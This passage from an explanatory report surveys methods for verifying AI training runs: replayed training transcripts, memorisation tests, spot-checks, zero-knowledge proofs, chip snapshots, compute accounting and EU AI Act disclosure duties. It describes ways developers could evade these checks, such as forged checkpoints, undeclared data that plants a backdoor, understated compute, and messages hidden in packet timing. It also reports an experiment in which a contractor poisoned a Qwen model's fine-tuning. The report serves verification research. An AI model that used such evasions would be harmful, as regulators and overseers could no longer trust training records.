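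The developer might have copied the teacher's answers before the company began watermarking them, or through a service that left the watermark off. It might have used a different company's model, whose watermark key the accuser does not have. The marked text might have been a small part of a large dataset, or concentrated in a subject that nobody thought to test. The developer might also have used the teacher only to score its own model's answers, so there would be no watermarked text to find.

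## Checking a training run from its records

A developer that wants to show how it trained a model can hand over the records of the run, which Choi and colleagues call a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in the order the algorithm used it, the code and settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier tests whether training on that data with those settings leads from the starting weights, through each checkpoint, to this exact model.

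A genuine and complete transcript makes it much easier to check claims about what a developer did not do. The verifier can search the declared data for a publisher's books, although a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases. The verifier can also count the training steps to work out how much computing power the run needed. Establishing that the transcript is genuine is harder, because a developer could invent one afterwards. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

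### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to check a run by repeating only parts of it. They had in mind disputes over who owns a model, and companies that pay others to do their training. Their procedure works like this:

1. The developer draws the starting weights at random from a declared distribution.
2. At each step, it records the settings, which training examples it used and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short code computed from data. Any change to the data gives a different code, so the developer cannot swap in other examples later.
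3. Every k steps, it saves a checkpoint.
4. After training, it encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. From then on it is committed to that version.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the starting weights, then finds the pairs of neighbouring checkpoints between which the weights moved furthest. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps on the recorded data.
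6. The verifier accepts the record if each result lies within a distance δ of the later checkpoint.

The verifier checks the largest weight changes between checkpoints because honest training mostly changes the weights a little at a time. Someone who invents checkpoints to save work will tend to leave a big jump between two of them.

A developer that started from an existing model also needs a record for that model, and for each earlier model back to one that started from random weights. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were drawn at random. For a run that supposedly started from random weights, the verifier compares the starting weights with the declared distribution. On a small image classifier, this test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps.

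### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Even an honest replay won't match the record exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store the last digit of a number that large. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Each training step builds on the results of the previous one, including its rounding errors.

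Jia and colleagues measured how fast these errors grow in an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They divided the error by the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. The result was about 0.001 when they repeated a single step and about 0.95 when they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Making the software use repeatable operations cut the whole-run error to 0.57, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

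The verifier therefore has to compare short segments and set δ above the honest error but well below the distance between unrelated models. Raising δ reduces false accusations but makes it easier to pass off forged minibatches like those described earlier.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computing power as training the model. Researchers have since found ways to make false proofs that pass early schemes of this kind. Even if the argument held, it would suit ownership disputes better than regulation, because a developer hiding illegal data might be willing to fake a clean record even if that took more computing power than training.

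### Fixing the seed and data order in advance

Choi and colleagues designed their method, proof of training data, for a developer willing to spend that much. Before training, the developer must calculate a random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data with different seeds. A public program then turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. A verifier can repeat the calculation from the hashes alone.

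If the developer changes one letter in one document, the seed, the starting weights and the entire data order change. It therefore can't replace a pirated book with a licensed one in the transcript and leave the rest unchanged. It also can't design examples to push the weights in a convenient direction at a particular step, because it must fix the data before it knows the weights at that step. The seed also limits tampering with the random numbers, although a developer can still try billions of seeds because it chooses r freely.

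The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training text during training, so nobody can set the data in advance. This leaves a serious gap in checks on post-training.

### Testing for recent memory

The verifier can replay only some segments, so Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less compute, which the verifier can run on every segment. They found that language models briefly overfit to text they have just trained on. For each item, they subtract the model's loss on that item from its average loss on text held out of training. This memorisation score tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item, then fades. If a developer claims that it used an item between checkpoints 6 and 7, the score should jump at checkpoint 7.

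This test avoids the main weakness of membership inference, which is the lack of a fair comparison. The random data order determines which items the developer holds out, so they come from the same source as the rest. The previous checkpoint shows how the model behaved just before it was trained on a given item.

The verifier can also estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped. Suppose it measures how much each item's score changed and sets a cut-off that 10 per cent of held-out items fall below, but only 1 per cent of items the model trained on. If the developer skipped half the segment, about 5.5 per cent of the claimed items will fall below the cut-off. Dividing 5.5 by 10 shows that at most about 55 per cent of the segment was skipped. For an honest segment, this upper limit would be 10 per cent.

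To test these checks, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved 18 checkpoints and simulated four kinds of cheating.

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Fills such a jump with invented, averaged checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data just before them |
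| Skips 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | The memorisation test, using 1 per cent of the data |
| Trains on extra, undeclared data in one segment | A larger change in the weights, then a replay of the segment |

The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have the text to test. In the experiment, replaying the segment did reveal additions of 50 per cent more data from the same source or 5 per cent from a collection of computer code. But a developer could add a small amount to a few segments, or skip some declared data so that the weights move no further than usual. A book of 100,000 tokens would be about 0.001 per cent of GPT-2's training text. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or small additions that plant a backdoor. The method is therefore better at confirming that declared data was used than at proving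 that nothing else was.

The new tests need about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any replays. The memory effect also appeared in Pythia models with up to a billion weights and was clearer in the larger ones. It was weaker near the end of training, when the weights change more slowly.

### How many segments to replay

If f of a run's N segments are false and the verifier replays q of them, chosen at random, its chance of picking at least one false segment is

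1 − C(N − f, q) / C(N, q)

where C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q segments from N. Suppose 10 of 1,000 segments are false and the verifier replays 100. Each false segment has a 90 per cent chance of escaping, so all ten escape about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the time.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Segments replayed | Chance of picking at least one false segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 per cent |
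| 10 | 100 | 65 per cent |
| 10 | 300 | 97 per cent |
| 100 | 30 | 96 per cent |

Spot-checks are very good at detecting widespread cheating but poor at finding a single false segment. This assumes that replaying a false segment always reveals it, and that the developer commits to its checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will choose.

### OVIG

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this kind of spot-check for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. The customer fixes the starting model, data, order and settings in advance. After training, the contractor publishes a hash of its checkpoints on a blockchain. A committee then replays intervals chosen using random numbers that become public only after the hash is published.

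The committee compares gradients, the adjustments that training would make next, instead of weights, because some training operations shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. A single overall distance can hide a change concentrated in a few values, so the committee compares the whole spread of differences with limits measured in honest runs on different chips, multiplied by three for safety.

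Su and colleagues tested contractors that skipped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, calculated at lower precision or altered the input data. OVIG rejected every interval in which they did so. The researchers also tested an attacker that knew OVIG's limits and tried to change 100 chosen predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Without any check, the attacker changed 86 of them. When it altered the training as much as OVIG's limits allowed, it changed none, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. At that spacing, the attack succeeded every time against a weight-distance check modelled on proof of learning.

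In another experiment, all ten attempts to plant a wrong prediction succeeded, while Qwen's overall accuracy changed by 0.024 percentage points. Someone who tested only the finished model's general performance would have had no reason to suspect anything.

For a run of a million steps, having a five-member committee replay 5 per cent of the intervals, or 25 out of 500, increased the total computation by 14.3 per cent. Replaying that many would catch a contractor with ten false intervals only about 40 per cent of the time. To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit, about $490 in that example, which a contractor loses if it fails the check. The risk of losing the deposit might stop a contractor from cutting corners to save money, but it would hardly deter a government hiding a military project.

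False alarms are also a risk. In the worst case tested, limits set on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals from another. At that rate, an honest contractor would have roughly a one in four chance of failing over 25 intervals. The overhead figures come from fine-tuning a single part of Qwen, with about 25 million weights, so they are weak evidence about pretraining a large model.

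### Signed bills of materials

The company that runs the computers could also keep the record itself. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains a model for a customer and issues a signed "bill of materials", which lists hashes of the data, the starting model and the finished model, along with the settings and software. As with a content credential, anybody with the platform's public key can check the signature, and they can also confirm that a given file matches the list.

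The document comes from the company that carried out the training and recorded the details as it happened, unlike a developer's description of its model. Producing the document took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

The documents are worthless if the platform's operator lies or someone steals its signing key. To stop customers from tampering with the record, the platform doesn't let them run their own code, and it supports only simple prediction tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow. That would be far too restrictive for a company developing a new language model. The platform also doesn't check what is in the data, so a customer could train on poisoned examples and still receive a valid document. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a proof of concept and suggest that secure hardware could later give customers more freedom.

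### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a verifier that they did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it. A developer could use one to prove that it trained a model on a fixed dataset while keeping the data and the weights secret.

The developer first commits to its data and weights by publishing short codes for them, then writes every step of the training as equations between whole numbers. The verifier tests these equations at random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a test at a random point will almost certainly expose a developer that claims the wrong line. Real systems use slightly more complicated curves and choose from about 2²⁵⁴ points, so a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. For operations that are not simple sums and products, the developer proves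 that each input and output appear together in an agreed table.

This arithmetic is exact, so the verifier needs no tolerance, but the developer has to replace the usual number formats with rounded whole numbers. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) found that their version worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent. They regard watermarking as a useful addition to such proofs but not a replacement for them.

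Early proofs of training mostly covered very simple models, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), which also describes zkDL, a system that proved updates to an eight-layer network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Kaizen, a 2024 system tested on an image classifier. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers much larger language models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

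| System | Size of model | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million weights | One update on 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | One training step | 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion weights | One LoRA step on one example | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |

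The verifier needed less than four seconds to check each of the steps that Liao and colleagues proved. Producing a proof is slower because the developer must account for every intermediate value and use numbers up to 256 bits long, whereas AI chips normally work with 8 or 16 bits. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the computation needed to prove a LoRA step at about 1,000 times that of the step itself. At that ratio, the chips that pretrained a model in two months would need more than 160 years to prove the training.

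Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training process would take too much computation to be practical for large language models. Despite its name, their system instead proves how well a model's finished weights predict a set of test texts. They estimate that this proof would take about two minutes to produce for a model with 13 billion weights. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't switch models or prepare for the test, but the proof contains no evidence about which data or procedure produced the weights.

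A proof of training can also let an auditor ask questions about the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that its weights came from training on a committed dataset. An auditor could in principle ask later whether the dataset contains a certain book, without seeing the rest of it. So far, though, the approach has worked only on small models. Proving one training step for an image model with 3.5 million weights took more than five minutes.

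### Cost, secrecy and missing runs

Replaying segments takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it would still be a large undertaking for the biggest models. If a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips for 60 days, replaying 1 per cent of the run would occupy 1,000 such chips for 60 days. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would need 2 terabytes per checkpoint, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill 2,000 terabytes. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's calculations. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to rerun a chosen segment with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeating this until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to replay.

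Setting the tolerance can itself take a lot of compute. *SciCheck* (2026) compares a submitted run with a complete reference run, and checking small networks this way took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining them. The spot-checks were a tiny part of that time, since replaying ten segments took 0.4 seconds for a network that took 25 seconds to retrain. A reference run for a leading model would take far too much compute, so a verifier would have to set its tolerance from short trial runs, as OVIG does.

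Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the verifier needs the training data, weights and code to replay a segment. The verifier could run the replays in a data centre that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible within one to five years. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the data and weights private, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that they still reveal the model's architecture.

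All these methods begin with a run that the developer has declared. A perfect transcript for one model is no evidence that the developer didn't train another. The transcript shows which text went into the model but not who or what wrote it, so a secret model could have generated the training data.

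## Checking hardware and ruling out undeclared training

Transcripts cover only the runs a developer declares. But a large secret run would still need thousands of chips, which a verifier can count. To rule out an undeclared run, the verifier tries to show that declared work accounts for nearly all the computing power the developer had.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They focus on chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide. The rules they have in mind cover thousands of chips running for several months, so a small fine-tuning run could go unnoticed.

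### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims. If all four are true, the developer cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

| What the verifier has to establish | Example of a violation | What an output watermark contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did the declared work as described | It invents a transcript | A little: a trace of the key can show that a model learned from marked text |
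| The declared work obeys the rules | It openly trains on forbidden data | Nothing, unless the rule concerns marking or training on marked text |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | It runs secret training on declared chips | Nothing |
| No hidden data centres exist | It runs an unregistered cluster in a disguised warehouse | Nothing |

A watermark can't reveal undeclared training because the developer may never publish any text from a secret model. If it did, it could leave the watermark off, or use its normal key so that the text seemed to come from a declared model.

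A cheating developer will choose whichever violation the verifier is least likely to catch. If the verifier would detect 95 per cent of false transcripts but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the developer will build a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to check all four claims, so a verifier using several would have a backup if one failed.

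### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100. The verifier wants to account for 90 days of use.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips × hours (10,000 × 2,160) | 21.6 million chip-hours |
| Operations per chip-hour at full speed | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Realistic utilisation | 50 per cent |
| Total available | 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations |
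| Less the declared training run | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Less declared use by customers | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Remainder to explain | 0.3 × 10²⁵ |

The remainder is only about 7 per cent of the total, but the developer could have used it to train a substantial undeclared model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the remainder would be enough to train it about nine times. The developer might explain the gap by showing that some chips were switched off for repairs, which electricity meters could confirm.

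Utilisation, the share of a chip's full speed that goes into useful work, is the hardest number to establish. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the task, and about 50 per cent is common in training. If the developer in the example secretly reached 55 per cent, it would gain 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations missing from the account. An honest developer that managed only 40 per cent would seem to be hiding a fifth of its capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume efficient use and offer technical help to developers that fall short.

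A developer could also exaggerate its declared work. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or give the verifier code with useless steps that it never ran. The verifier can search for near-identical jobs, but useless steps in complicated code are harder to spot.

Power measurements offer a separate check, since chips doing secret work use electricity. However, the energy each operation needs depends on the number format, the amount of data moving through memory and the temperature. Meta noticed that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

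The verifier can also compare power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes recordings of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 during training, ordinary model use and non-AI work, including some with training hidden within periods declared as serving users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but that nobody has systematically tested them against developers trying to disguise training.

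Even a small percentage error matters in a large data centre. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent uncertainty could hide the equivalent of 5,000 chips working full time.

### Weight snapshots

Compute accounting measures how much work the chips did, but the verifier also needs to know what the work was. Shavit proposes making each chip keep a record that the verifier can match to a training transcript:

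1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and stores it where the developer cannot change it.
3. An inspector later picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that created them, which the verifier checks by replaying parts of it.

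The developer can't replace the weights with innocuous ones just before a snapshot, because it doesn't know when the snapshot will happen. A snapshot from a secret run should be very hard to explain with a false transcript, since two different runs would almost never produce the same weights. But nobody has proved that such a forgery is infeasible, and Shavit leaves this as an open problem.

The inspector needs to find only one incriminating chip. Suppose each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and a secret run used 1 per cent of the developer's chips for 30 days. Each of those chips has a 95 per cent chance (1 − e⁻³) of having recorded at least one snapshot. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.95 per cent chance of holding evidence, and the chance that n inspections find some is

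1 − (1 − 0.0095)ⁿ

This reaches 90 per cent at about 240 inspections. If the run used only one chip in 10,000, the inspector would need to check about 24,000.

Shavit estimates that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are 10 million chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), so the same plan would need roughly twice as many inspectors.

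Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Chips used for training also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Until researchers find one, some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer could secretly train models on those.

### Attestation and trust in chips

Secure hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what code and data it processed. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) demonstrated this with a prototype that uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. When the server starts, the module records hashes of the server's software so that any later change is detectable. It then signs a certificate linking the training code and data to the finished weights. The prototype covered only fine-tuning,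 and no third party had audited it.

Baker and colleagues want to cover undeclared runs too, by using chips that will run only approved system software. That software would create a certificate for every job, so the developer could not leave out the certificate for a secret run.

This depends on the chip's security features working, and their record is poor. A graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020, even though it had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's related security technologies. Updates can fix some firmware flaws but usually not hardware flaws, which may require replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

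Inspections can make physical tampering riskier. Shavit argues that most physical attacks on a chip would leave damage that an inspector could find, especially if the chip had packaging designed to show interference. Ansari considers making tampering detectable a more realistic standard than making it impossible.

Inspectors would have more trouble with a backdoor that the manufacturer built into every chip, because there would be no untouched chip for comparison. This is a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China, since each might suspect the other's chipmakers. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

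### Recording a cluster's traffic

Putting the monitoring equipment outside the chips avoids some of these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would sit on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway would hash the content of everything that enters or leaves and send the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data.

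The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the declared work to check that it produces the recorded outputs. If the developer had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records would expose the misreporting about 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic there was.

An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of the signal going to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that the gateway sends only the agreed hashes and isn't leaking the developer's secrets. The verifier needs to know that the developer isn't hiding messages in the traffic, for example by encoding secret results in tiny delays between packets. The gateway therefore changes the packets' timing and rewrites technical fields that could carry a message. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers for this, and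 the design never requires them to trust the same processor.

The gateway doesn't prevent a secret training run, but it makes the resulting weights harder to take out of the data centre. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody carried them out on a disk or installed a hidden connection. The developer might also use the secret model inside the building, for example to help with its research. Cankaya and colleagues have specified a design and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

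Recording traffic between individual chips would give the verifier a closer view of the training. But Baker and colleagues say that capturing all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment closest to the chips.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret training run also needs people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Some staff might know a declaration is false even if they don't know the purpose of the undeclared work. For instance, an engineer might notice that a cluster was busy in a month when the company said it was idle.

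Companies may watch their employees closely, so whistleblowers need a safe way to speak. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send many employees to an office that the verifier controls. Because so many would go, a visit would not reveal who had reported something. The verifier could also interview staff and look for contradictions, limiting the questions to agreed topics to protect trade secrets.

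These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. They may weaken as AI does more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a project. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the developer's cooperation, but other countries may find their evidence hard to check.

### Hidden data centres and small sites

A verifier can look for an unregistered data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power use, but these are less distinctive at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's site descriptions with the time each site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming H100 chips at 50 per cent utilisation. They list 10²⁴ operations as the training limit in the proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

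| Number of chips | What an outsider might see | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers or chillers, and a constant load of 10 megawatts | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of satellite detection in which a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They conclude that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ operations could therefore fail because of sites far smaller than the ones satellites reliably find.

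A developer could also spread one training run over several small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency, so they argue that verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Tracking each chip from the factory would help with both problems, because the verifier would know who had the chip even if the building looked ordinary. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment needed to produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

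### How soon these checks could work

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their plan uses confidential computing, a security feature already in some chips that lets people run agreed tests on secret data. It also uses new monitoring devices outside the chips, which they think engineers might build and install in as little as several months. A secure data centre that both sides had inspected would run the most sensitive tests.

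Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms separately. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, as are programs that recognise training when the cloud company cooperates. Built-in meters that count a chip's operations still need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. The total is five and a half to eight years, so a country hoping to meet the five-year estimate would have to rely mainly on existing chip features and external devices.

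Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known data centres than hidden ones, because inspectors could switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify, as the draft treaty requires. In the forum overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly writes that if countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them switch the chips back on for permitted work.

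## What the law requires on marking and on training

Most of the hardware checks above are still proposals. The laws now in force require much less, mainly that developers describe their training in writing. They separately require marks on AI output.

The EU's AI Act places its marking and training duties on different kinds of company. Article 50(2), on marking, covers providers of AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots and image generators. Article 53, which covers training, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the networks inside those products. Anthropic and OpenAI are both kinds of provider, but a small company that builds a chatbot on another company's model must make sure the chatbot's output is marked and usually doesn't have to report to anyone how the model was trained.

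| | Marking | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| What they must provide | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | A public summary of training content, technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| Who enforces it | National market surveillance authorities, and the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
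| Start date | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for older products | December 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine for breaking the marking rules at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same maximum for breaking the rules on training summaries.

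### Marking under the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but it doesn't prescribe a method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports Bontcheva's explanation that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold (about 150 words) with major providers.

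The code encourages companies to include the system's name, the company's name and the time in the metadata, and allows them to add the model's version number. It suggests no field for the data, computing power or procedure used in training.

Signatories must offer a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. Signatories may restrict their text watermark detectors to verified experts until more reliable methods exist. By February 2, 2027, they must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the content that identifies which detector to use.

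According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by November 18, 2026, and 219 had signed the section on labelling deepfakes and published text. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and may receive more requests for information.

An authority can test a watermark directly, without relying on the company's claims. If it asks a chatbot for 1,000 long passages and the company's detector finds the mark in 800, the detection rate is about 80 per cent, give or take 2.5 percentage points. But the code sets no minimum rate, so the authority can't use it to judge whether 80 per cent is good enough. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against internal ones, and the authorities can review the results.

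### What developers must disclose about training

Developers must use the Commission's template for the public summary of training content. The summary covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, and gives the amount of each type of content only in broad ranges. For scraped material, the developer names its crawlers, describes what they collected and when, and lists the top 10 per cent of domains. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

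If a developer scraped a million domains, its list would include 100,000 of them. A publisher whose site isn't listed learns little, because the site could be among the other 900,000. If the site is listed, the publisher knows that the developer scraped it, but not necessarily which articles. For a pirated copy of a novel, the list would show at most the domain of whoever posted it. The summary can therefore help show that a developer used a source, but it is almost no help in showing that the developer didn't use one.

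Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026, and none from a major provider, although enforcement had not yet begun. OpenAI has published summaries since. Blankvoort and colleagues also wrote 242 questions for assessing a summary's transparency and usefulness. An outsider can use these questions to show that a summary is vague or visibly incomplete, but would need other evidence to discover that a clear, apparently complete summary omits a dataset.

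The technical documentation is more detailed but not public. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must cover the model's training and testing, and developers must give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers that release a model's weights and other specified information under an open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Exempt developers must still publish a summary.

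The amount of computation used to train a model helps determine which duties apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure.

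The developer normally supplies the number of operations. A developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ could avoid the presumption by reporting 0.9 × 10²⁵. An outsider who had counted its chips might not notice, because lower utilisation would explain the difference. Article 53 allows the Commission to prescribe calculation methods that would make the documentation "comparable and verifiable".

### Who checks a training summary

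The AI Office enforces the duty to publish a summary, but it does not have to check each summary against the training data. According to Recital 108, part of the Act's preamble, the Office should monitor whether developers have met their summary and copyright duties without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

If the AI Office doubts a summary, the Commission may request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with help from independent experts.

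*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what access the European Commission may demand to evaluate a model. This access may include the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

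This goes far beyond black-box access, but the regulation's list does not mention training data, checkpoints or logs. The list isn't exhaustive, and the Commission could probably request such records under Article 91, but only if the developer had kept them. These articles do not require developers to keep a full training transcript.

The duty to publish a summary also applies only to models that a company places on the EU market. A company that trains a model purely for its own research and never places it there doesn't have to publish one, so the summaries can't reveal every training run.

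### Whether marking can satisfy a training duty

These rules do not let a developer meet a training duty by marking its output. The code of practice on marking covers only the Act's transparency duties for AI-generated content, which the European Commission describes as complementing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's template for the training summary is mandatory.

Article 53 requires a developer to supply, among other things, a description of the training process, which a watermark does not contain. The best legal argument for substituting a watermark would rest on Article 53(4), which lets a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard show "alternative adequate means of compliance". But that developer would still have to supply what the article requires. A company could at most cite its watermark to support one statement in its documentation,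 for example about how it keeps its own model's output out of new training data.

### California and China

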